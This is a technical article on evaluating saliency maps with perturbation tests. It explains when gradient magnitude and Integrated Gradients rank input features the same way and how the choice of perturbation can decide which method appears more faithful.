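# Gradient magnitude and Integrated Gradients in faithfulness tests: does the verdict depend on the saliency method?

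## What a perturbation test of a saliency map measures

A saliency map scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it matters to the model's output. The parts are pixels or small patches in an image, and tokens (words or word fragments) in a text. Engineers and auditors use these maps to find out which parts of the input a prediction depends on. A map can look sensible and still be wrong about the model, so researchers check it with a perturbation test. They alter the parts with the highest scores, run the model again and measure how much the output changes.

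An attribution method produces a saliency map from a model and an input. *Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes twelve such methods and points out that different methods can give different maps for the same model and input. Gradient magnitude, one of the simplest, scores each part of the input by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that part. Integrated Gradients (IG) averages that response along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Researchers often run a perturbation test with one method, commonly gradient magnitude, and repeat it with IG to show that their conclusion does not depend on the method. How much the repetition can show depends on what a single run of the test measures.

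### Maps and target scores

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, also detected a cow, and computed one map for each label. The maps showed that the classifier recognised only the white sheep as sheep and classified the black one as a cow, possibly because its training data held few black sheep.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, gives the example of a multiple-choice question that a model answers with "Forest". A saliency map scores each word of the question by how much it contributed to that answer.

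The sheep photograph has two maps because each explains a different number. The number a map explains is called the target score. It can be the probability of a class, its logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) or the difference between two logits. The tester must use the same target score throughout the test. If the model labels the intact photograph "sheep", the tester keeps recording the score for "sheep" after altering the image, even if the model now gives it another label.

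### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier papers often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons the model never used, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case.

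They therefore argue that human opinion of a map cannot measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether the map was right would already understand the model and would not need the map. Measuring whether the explanations help users make better decisions does not work either. Suppose, they say, that a system highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

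In real data too, the map that does better on one of the two properties can do worse on the other. DeYoung and colleagues compared gradient scores with attention weights, which the network itself computes when it combines tokens. On six of their seven datasets, the attention weights agreed more closely than the gradient scores with the evidence that human annotators had marked. On all seven, removing the tokens ranked highest by the gradient lowered the predicted probability more than removing those ranked highest by attention. Some of these differences are small, but a reader who judged the maps by eye would mostly have picked the attention maps, whose top tokens had less effect on the prediction.

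Faithfulness is hard to define even after this separation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree. Boggust and colleagues go further and reject faithfulness as a productive goal; they would break it into narrower properties, such as sensitivity to the input and to the model's parameters. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, keep the concept but call it incompletely specified. They say everyone agrees that an explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but that this requirement doesn't specify what the explanation claims. High scores on three words can mean that the output would fall without those words, or that those words alone would be enough to produce it. An evaluator therefore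 has to choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number. This last position is the most useful for someone running a test, because it gives them specific choices to state and defend.

### The test, step by step

Many later tests resemble the one that Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) ran on colour images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They computed a saliency map for the class that the network predicted. One of their methods was gradient magnitude, which they call sensitivity analysis. They divided the image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the patches by saliency. Then they overwrote the top patch with random colours, recorded the class score, and continued down the ranking for 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process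 ten times to even out the randomness of the colours, and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three collections.

The replacement value is what the tester puts in place of a removed part. It can be random colours, zero or a blur. For text, the tester can use a mask token or simply delete the part.

Damage anywhere in an image tends to lower the score, so a falling score alone is weak evidence for a saliency map. Samek and colleagues therefore also ran the procedure with the patches in random order, as a random control. The evidence for a map is how much faster the score falls when patches are perturbed in the map's order than in random order.

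Comparing a saliency map with a random ordering can overturn the first impression. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, the gradient maps did worse than random ordering. On the MIT Places test images, with the same classifier, they did better than random, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's training on MIT Places, which they think made its gradients less reliable on SUN397 images. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not isolate it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. Under their definitions, the faithfulness of an explanation system depends on the distribution of inputs and may need measuring again in each new setting.

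### Four scores

Write $f(x)$ for the target score at the input $x$. Let $x_{-k}$ be the input after the tester has replaced its $k$ highest-ranked parts, and $x_{+k}$ an input in which only those $k$ parts are present. If the test runs for $L$ steps, Samek and colleagues summarise it by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in the target score:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x_{-k})\right]$$

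They then average over all images, and a larger value is better. The deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues is the area under the same kind of curve, with the fraction of removed pixels on the horizontal axis. Their insertion score runs the other way: the tester starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most salient pixels first. With equal steps, the two areas are close to simple averages:

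$$\text{Deletion} \approx \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} \approx \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x_{+k})$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Deletion and AOPC give the same information when they use the same steps and replacement values, since one is roughly $f(x)$ minus the other.

DeYoung and colleagues define the corresponding pair for text, with the predicted class's probability as the target score:

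$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_{+k})$$

High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence without the top tokens. Low sufficiency means that the top tokens alone keep the model's confidence up, so a lower score is better, despite the name. The number of top tokens, $k$, is either set to the average length of the evidence that annotators marked in each dataset, or the scores are averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Dasgupta and colleagues instead use "sufficiency" to mean the probability that another input to which the same explanation applies also receives the same prediction.

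These scores can rank the same maps differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four on/off features whose output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which measures how badly the map's numbers predict the changes in output, here when single features are switched off.

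| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores best in one column. Map A reproduces the four single-feature drops exactly, but the features interact. Switching off features 3 and 4 together causes a drop of 19 points, compared with 14 for features 1 and 2. The best map differs between columns because the three criteria measure different things, not because of noise or faulty measurement.

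The same happens with trained networks. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, the gradient scores of DeYoung and colleagues were better than the random control on comprehensiveness (0.059 against 0.034) but worse on sufficiency (0.136 against 0.122). For images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers a reason why deletion and insertion favour different maps. Deletion first tests inputs close to the real image, which suits a sharp map. Insertion starts far from the real image, which suits a more spread-out map because it adds useful secondary detail early.

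### Why one result reflects three things

A perturbation test yields one number, which depends on the model, the attribution method and the perturbation. Samek and colleagues make this point in an appendix about a related measure, the gap between the curve for removing the most relevant patches first and the curve for removing the least relevant first. They write that a large gap indicates a good map, a good scoring function and a perturbation that removes information cleanly.

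Their experiments vary the saliency method, the classifier and the perturbation in turn. With the classifier and perturbation fixed, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, beat gradient magnitude on all three image collections. (Several of the researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation.) When they followed one network through its training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the AOPC rose and fell with the network's accuracy. When they kept the classifier and the maps but blurred the patches instead of filling them with random colours, the curve stayed fairly flat, because the network could still classify the blurred images.

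If replacing the top tenth of the patches lowers the target score no more than the random control does, there are at least three possible causes, and the result alone cannot distinguish them. The map may have ranked the wrong patches highest. The model may use evidence spread across the whole image, as Samek and colleagues suggest for cluttered scenes, in which case no ranking could do much better than chance. Or the replacement may have left the information in place.

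To check whether a finding depends on the attribution method, the tester computes new maps with a second method and repeats the test, keeping the model, inputs, target score and replacement value the same. A finding is the conclusion drawn from the test, for example that the maps beat the random control or that one model's maps are more faithful than another's. If the finding fails or reverses with another reasonable method, it is method-specific.

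On FEVER, the comprehensiveness score depended heavily on the saliency method. With attention weights, it was 0.037, barely above the control's 0.034, and a tester who stopped there might have concluded that no small set of tokens mattered much to the model. DeYoung and colleagues also tried LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. With LIME, the score for the same network and data was 0.212, about six times the control's, so the weak first result came from the saliency method.

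Integrated Gradients also has a setting that gradient magnitude lacks: the IG baseline, the reference input where the path starts. It is easy to confuse with the replacement value, because the literature uses "baseline" for both. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for the values that removed features revert to, and *Making Sense of Dependence* uses it for the black image that insertion starts from.

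The IG baseline and the replacement value are separate choices, even when a tester uses a black image for both. The baseline helps determine the scores, and so the ranking. The tester applies the replacement value only after the ranking exists, and it affects the outputs recorded from then on. Boggust and colleagues describe a model that detects bone fractures in X-rays, where a fracture often appears as a black line. With an all-black baseline, the pixels of that line equal the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives them a score of zero and the test does not remove them among the first. Changing the replacement value from black to grey would not change those scores.

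## How the two maps are computed and when they must agree

Gradient magnitude and Integrated Gradients both start from the gradient of the target score, which is the score's rate of change with respect to each part of the input. For some models and inputs, the two methods must rank the parts in the same order. A perturbation test uses only this order, so in those cases repeating the test with Integrated Gradients would give the same result and check nothing.

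### Gradient magnitude

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They begin with a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and take the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $x$ it behaves almost like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives at $x$. For an image $z$ near $x$,

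$$f(z) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(z_i - x_i)$$

They therefore use the derivatives as if they were weights, and score each part by the size of its derivative:

$$G_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The calculation takes one forward pass, which runs the network on the input to produce the target score, and one backward pass, which works back through the layers to produce all the derivatives at once. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value. In text, each token enters the network as an embedding (a vector of numbers), so it has a vector of derivatives, and the tester can use the length of the derivative vector as the token's score.

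Simonyan and colleagues interpret a high score to mean that a small change to the pixel would affect the class score a lot. The absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so a pixel that counts against the class can score as high as one that counts for it. For this reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left gradient magnitude out of their experiments in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

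### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients. With $x'$ for the IG baseline, the score of part $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative with respect to part $i$ along that line, and the factor in front of it is how much part $i$ changes. This factor is zero if the part has the same value in the input as in the baseline, so the black pixels of the fracture in the X-ray example score zero with a black baseline.

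In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

1. Choose a baseline $x'$ and a number of steps $m$.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, build the intermediate input $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each intermediate input and record the derivatives of the target score.
4. Average the derivatives for each part and multiply the average by $x_i - x'_i$.
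5. Add up all the scores and compare the total with $f(x) - f(x')$. If they are far apart, increase $m$.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000. With $m$ steps, Integrated Gradients needs $m$ backward passes per input, while gradient magnitude needs one. Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images from each of their collections. For that many images, gradient magnitude needs 5,040 backward passes and Integrated Gradients with 100 steps needs 504,000. The steps are independent, so a tester can run many in parallel.

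Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the raw class score, a logit, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues define Integrated Gradients for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Someone who compares the two methods as originally described would therefore change both the saliency method and the target score.

### Completeness

Step 5 of the procedure works because the exact scores add up to the change in the target score between the baseline and the input. This property is completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, derive it from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the target score at each point of the path, so that $g(0) = f(x')$ and $g(1) = f(x)$. By the chain rule,

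$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of $g'$ from 0 to 1 equals $g(1) - g(0)$. Integrating the sum term by term gives

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)$$

The derivation assumes that the derivatives exist along the path. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero. A path usually crosses such kinks at isolated points, which do not affect the integral, but it can also run along a kink. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink at every point, so the integral is undefined. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) connects networks of this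 kind to smooth approximations, which replace ReLU with a rounded curve called softplus, and shows that the IG scores coincide. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the smooth version gives each part half the total.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the parts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that it is a single equation with as many unknowns as there are parts. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline. The straight path gives each part 0.5. A path that raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, because the output stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to move. Both divisions satisfy completeness. Checking that the IG scores add up correctly therefore tests the numerical integration but doesn't show whether the ranking is right.

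### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the attribution method's errors from those of the model and the perturbation, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that an attribution method should have regardless of the data.

Their sensitivity axiom has two requirements. Under sensitivity (a), if the input and the baseline differ in only one part and the outputs differ, that part must get a nonzero score. Under sensitivity (b), a part that the function does not depend on must get a score of zero.

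Gradient magnitude fails sensitivity (a). Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which equals $\min(x, 1)$. When the input changes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only the input can have caused this rise, but its derivative at 2 is zero because the function is flat there. This is called saturation, where a feature has already had its effect on the output and small changes in it no longer matter.

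Saturation also appears in large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that when an image's pixel intensities were scaled up from zero to their real values, the activations inside Inception, an image classifier, levelled off as the image approached full intensity. The researchers hypothesize that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. If so, gradient magnitude would tend to underrate some of the features the network relies on most. The levelling is only indirect evidence for this, because it does not show which pixels have lost their gradient.

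Integrated Gradients meets sensitivity (a). When only one part differs from the baseline, every other part has a distance of zero and so a score of zero, and by completeness the remaining part must receive the whole change in output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states that completeness implies sensitivity (a) for Integrated Gradients and for other methods whose path moves each part in one direction only, but not for attribution methods in general. This corrects Sundararajan and colleagues, who write that completeness alone implies sensitivity (a). A method could, for instance, satisfy completeness by giving the credit to an unchanged part.

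The other axiom, implementation invariance, concerns networks that compute the same function in different ways. An attribution method is implementation-invariant if it gives all such networks the same map. Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad h(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give equal outputs for every input. At $(3, 1)$ the derivatives are 1 and −1 in both networks, so gradient magnitude gives both parts of the input a score of 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. These two methods use only the derivatives of the function as a whole. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, give the two networks different maps. Both pass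 scores back through the layers by their own rules, so the result depends on how the layers are arranged.

| Property | Requirement | Gradient magnitude | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity (a) | A single changed part that changes the output gets a nonzero score | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity (b) | A part that the function ignores gets zero | Yes | Yes |
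| Implementation invariance | Networks with identical outputs get identical maps | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | The map of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their maps | No | Yes |

Gradient magnitude fails linearity only because of the absolute value. For example, the models $f = x$ and $f = -x$ each have gradient magnitude 1, but their sum is the zero model, which has gradient magnitude 0 rather than 2.

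Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that a set of such axioms singles out Integrated Gradients. Later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four replacements, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a given class that satisfies a given set of axioms. These results are a good reason to choose Integrated Gradients over other methods that divide up a change in output. They do not imply that its ranking will do better in a perturbation test, because none of the axioms is about how the scores should be ranked. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that a method can satisfy the axioms without producing a useful explanation.

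### Rates and contributions

Gradient magnitude measures how fast the output changes near this input. Integrated Gradients measures how much each part contributed to the change in output from the IG baseline. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, and illustrate them with a model of the capital that two investments will produce in ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar would return almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But if the investor has already put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributed \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second \$10,000. The ranking reverses even though the model is linear and both sets of numbers are exact. Simonyan and colleagues start from the idea that the size of a weight gives a pixel's importance. This is correct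 if importance means the effect of a small change to the pixel, but not if it means how much the pixel contributed to the output.

An IG score still does not measure the drop in output from removing one part. In $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, each part scores 0.5, but setting either to zero lowers the output by 1. Ancona and colleagues found a similar difference for an image of a handwritten zero. They compared IG with occlusion, which scores each pixel by the drop in output when that pixel alone is set to zero, and then removed pixels in the order of each map. The output changed faster at first in the occlusion order, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more in the IG order. They conclude that occlusion better describes the effect of each pixel alone and that IG better describes the effect of many together. This comparison used one image, but their explanation is consistent with the product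 example.

### A worked example

A model with three inputs is enough to separate the sources of disagreement:

$$f(x) = 4x_1 + x_2 + 2.5\,\min(x_3, 1)$$

Let the input be $x = (0.5,\ 3,\ 2)$ and the IG baseline $x' = (0, 0, 0)$. The output is $2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5$ at the input and 0 at the baseline.

The derivative is 4 with respect to $x_1$ and 1 with respect to $x_2$, whatever their values. With respect to $x_3$, it is 2.5 when $x_3 < 1$ and 0 when $x_3 > 1$. Since $x_3 = 2$ at the input, the gradient magnitudes there are 4, 1 and 0.

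For Integrated Gradients, the derivatives for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are constant along the path, so their scores are $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ and $3 \times 1 = 3$. At point $\alpha$ of the path, $x_3$ equals $2\alpha$. Its derivative is 2.5 in the first half of the path, where $x_3$ is below 1, and zero in the second half, where $x_3$ is above 1. The derivative averages 1.25 over the path, so the score is $2 \times 1.25 = 2.5$. The three scores add up to 7.5, as completeness requires.

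Between these two maps lies gradient × input, which multiplies the derivative at the input by the input's value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Researchers first proposed multiplying the gradient by the input to make saliency maps sharper. Ancona and colleagues remark that it is unclear how much of the added sharpness comes from the image itself, which is now a factor in every score. Integrated Gradients reduces to the same product with a zero baseline and a single step, since the only point on the path is then the input.

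| Map | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 4 | 1 | 0 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 3 | 0 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ |

No feature has the same rank under gradient magnitude and Integrated Gradients, and comparing both with gradient × input separates two causes. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline moves $x_2$ ahead of $x_1$, because $x_2$ has a small derivative but is six times as far from its baseline as $x_1$. Averaging the gradient along the path then moves $x_3$ from last place to second, because the average includes the part of the path where $x_3$ still affects the output.

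The gradient × input scores add up to only 5, and the missing 2.5 is the contribution of the saturated part. With 20 steps, Integrated Gradients gives $x_3$ a score of 2.25 and a total of 7.25, about 3% too low. A perturbation test would first remove $x_1$ under one map and $x_2$ under the other. Which order looks better also depends on the replacement value.

### When the rankings must agree

The two causes of disagreement also show when there can be none. Write $d_i = x_i - x'_i$ for the distance, $g_i$ for the derivative at the input and $\bar g_i$ for the average derivative along the path. Gradient magnitude ranks the parts by $|g_i|$. Integrated Gradients, if the tester ignores the signs of its scores, ranks them by

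$$|\text{IG}_i| = |d_i| \cdot |\bar g_i|$$

Suppose that the average derivatives are proportional to the derivatives at the input, so that $\bar g_i = c\,g_i$ with the same nonzero $c$ for every part, and that all parts lie equally far from the baseline, so that $|d_i| = D$. Then $|\text{IG}_i| = D\,|c|\,|g_i|$, and the two maps rank the parts identically by absolute value. This agreement can fail if the tester sorts the signed IG scores instead, because a part with a large negative contribution then moves from near the top to the bottom.

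A linear model always satisfies the condition on the derivatives. Its derivative for part $i$ is the weight $w_i$ at every point, so $c = 1$ and

$$\text{IG}_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

which is weight times distance from the baseline. With a zero baseline this is also gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues prove that in a linear model gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and three other methods all produce the same scores. They also found a trained network that came close to this case, a very shallow one that classified film reviews as positive or negative. All five methods gave equivalent results on it, and Ancona and colleagues infer that each word contributed to the output almost independently of its context. Gradient magnitude was not among the five, and as the investment example shows, it can rank the parts differently even in an exactly linear model when the distances are unequal.

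The derivatives also stay proportional in a model with one layer, $f(x) = H(\sum_i w_i x_i)$, where $H$ is any smooth function, such as an S-shaped curve. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, write out both maps for it. With $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$ at the input and $s' = \sum_i w_i x'_i$ at the baseline, they are

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = H'(s)\,w_i, \qquad \text{IG}_i = \frac{H(s) - H(s')}{s - s'}\;w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

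In each formula, the factor in front of $w_i$ is the same for every part, so it does not affect the ranking unless it is zero. If the S-curve is almost flat at $s$, all the derivatives are tiny, but they have shrunk by the same proportion and keep their order. Saturation therefore changes the ranking only when it affects some parts more than others, as it does with $x_3$ in the worked example.

A deep network can meet the condition too, if it uses ReLUs and has no biases (the constants that a layer normally adds to its weighted sums). Multiply the input of such a network by a positive number $\alpha$. Every weighted sum in the first layer grows by the factor $\alpha$, and since $\text{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so does everything the layer passes on. The same happens in each later layer, and therefore

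$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

and the two factors of $\alpha$ cancel. With a zero baseline, the points $\alpha x$ are exactly the path of Integrated Gradients. The derivative is thus constant along the whole path, its average equals its value at the input, and

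$$\text{IG}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass gives the exact IG scores. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to avoid computing gradients along the path, and removes the biases from ordinary networks to make this possible. It also extends the result to functions for which $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ with $k \geq 1$. For these functions, the average derivative along the path is $1/k$ times the derivative at the input, so the ranking is again unchanged. For example, $x_1 x_2$ has $k = 2$, and at $(1, 1)$ both derivatives are 1 and both IG scores are 0.5. Gradient × input is complete in every bias-free ReLU network, not only in linear models as Sarpong and Commey write.

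For the result to hold, the target score must be a logit or a difference of logits. With three or more classes, a probability depends on several logits in proportions that change along the path, so its derivatives need not stay proportional. The baseline must also be zero in the values the network receives. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted an average training image from their network's training inputs, so an input of zeros represented that average image, not a black one. Most importantly, the result assumes a network without biases, and ordinary networks have them. In the worked example, the term $\min(x_3, 1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_3)$ needs biases to flatten at 1.

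Even when the derivatives used by the two methods are proportional, the rankings can differ if the features lie at different distances from the baseline, because IG multiplies by those distances. In the worked example, at the input $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$, no part of the function is saturated and all three features are equally far from the baseline. The gradient magnitudes are 4, 1 and 2.5, the IG scores are 2, 0.5 and 1.25, and the rankings match. At $(2, 2, 2)$ the distances are still equal, but $x_3$ is saturated. The gradient magnitudes are 4, 1 and 0 and the IG scores are 8, 2 and 2.5, so gradient magnitude ranks $x_2$ above $x_3$, while IG ranks $x_3$ above $x_2$.

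When the derivatives are proportional and the largest distance is $r$ times the smallest, the two maps must rank two parts in the same order if one part's gradient magnitude is more than $r$ times the other's. The distances do not vary enough to reverse that order. For example, distances that vary by a factor of two can only swap parts whose gradient magnitudes are within a factor of two of each other. In a photograph with a black baseline, a pure black pixel has a distance of zero, so $r$ has no limit and no ranking is guaranteed. For an image made only of black and white pixels, a mid-grey baseline makes all the distances equal.

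When a part of the input consists of several numbers, agreement also requires the tester to combine them in the same way under both methods. Suppose each token has a two-number embedding, and the tester scores it by the length of its gradient vector under one method and by the sum of its IG scores under the other. Let the model be linear, with both tokens at distance 5 from the baseline. Token A has derivatives $(3, 4)$ and differs from its baseline by $(4, -3)$. Its gradient magnitude is 5, but its IG scores are 12 and −12, which sum to zero. Token B has derivatives $(1, 0)$ and differs from its baseline by $(5, 0)$, so its gradient magnitude is 1 and its IG scores sum to 5. The two methods rank the tokens in opposite orders even though the model is linear and the distances are equal.

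## Choosing a perturbation that does not decide the result in advance

In the three-feature example, gradient magnitude ranks the features in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, and Integrated Gradients ranks them $x_2, x_3, x_1$. Both maps are correct by their own definitions. A perturbation test is supposed to show which order better reflects what the output depends on, but here the answer reverses when the perturbation changes.

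### Two tests of the same maps

Suppose the tester replaces the features with zero, one after another. The output starts at 7.5. Zeroing $x_1$ lowers it by 2, zeroing $x_2$ by 3 and zeroing $x_3$ by 2.5, whatever the order. In the IG order the output goes from 7.5 to 4.5, 2 and 0. In the gradient order it goes from 7.5 to 5.5, 2.5 and 0. With the fraction of removed features on the horizontal axis and straight lines between the points, the area under the IG curve is

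$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{7.5}{2} + 4.5 + 2 + \frac{0}{2}\right) \approx 3.42$$

The same calculation gives 3.92 for the gradient order and an average of 3.75 over all six possible orders, which serves as the random control. A lower area is better, so the IG map does better than the random control and the gradient map does worse.

Now suppose the tester leaves the features in place, adds noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to the top-ranked one, and records the mean squared change in the output. The noise is small enough that $x_3$ stays above 1, where the function is flat. The function multiplies noise on $x_1$, the gradient's first choice, by 4, so the mean squared change is $16\sigma^2$. For $x_2$, IG's first choice, it is $\sigma^2$, and for the saturated $x_3$ it is zero. Choosing a feature at random gives $17\sigma^2/3$ on average.

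| Test | Gradient magnitude | Random control | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero: area under the curve (lower is better) | 3.92 | 3.75 | 3.42 |
| Add small noise to the top feature: mean squared change (higher is better) | $16\sigma^2$ | $5.67\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |

Zeroing features measures their contributions, as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does, while small noise measures local rates of change, as gradient magnitude does. Switching between these perturbations reverses the finding "this map beats random" for both methods. The random control does not prevent this, because it measures the perturbation's average damage, while the bias comes from which features the perturbation affects most.

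### Zeros favour Integrated Gradients and small noise favours the gradient

The same coupling appears in every linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If the tester replaces feature $i$ with a value $c_i$, the output falls by

$$w_i\,(x_i - c_i)$$

This is the IG score of feature $i$ with $c$ as the IG baseline. The deletion score is lowest when the largest falls come first, so sorting by these IG scores gives the best order. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves this for zero replacement (the "baseline" in the title is the replacement value). Gradient × input, occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks, tie with Integrated Gradients because they all produce the same ranking in a linear model. The same orders are optimal for insertion.

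The result requires signed scores. For $f = 3x_1 - 5x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, a tester who sorts the IG scores by absolute value zeroes $x_2$ first, and the output rises from −2 to 3.

Picard and colleagues also claim that under uniform noise, saliency (their term for the gradient) and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, get the best deletion scores. As stated, this claim has the wrong sign. The tester adds noise between 0 and 1 to the feature's value. The noise has mean ½, so perturbing feature $i$ changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, which is a rise if the weight is positive. Take two features with weights 4 and 1. Perturbing the feature with the larger weight first raises the expected output by 2 and then by 2.5 in total, while the other order raises it by 0.5 and then by 2.5. A lower output gives a better deletion score, so starting with the smaller weight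 scores better. The proof derives the correct sum but then sorts the weights in the order that maximises it. Picard and colleagues also define saliency as the signed weight $w_i$, which puts negative weights last, whereas gradient magnitude sorts by $|w_i|$.

A corrected version holds for gradient magnitude. Let the noise $\xi_i$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independently for each feature, and let $S$ be the set of perturbed features. The expected output of a linear model then doesn't change at all, and every order gets the same expected deletion score. The tester has to measure the size of the change instead:

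$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x + \xi) - f(x)\big)^2\right] \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{i \in S} \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

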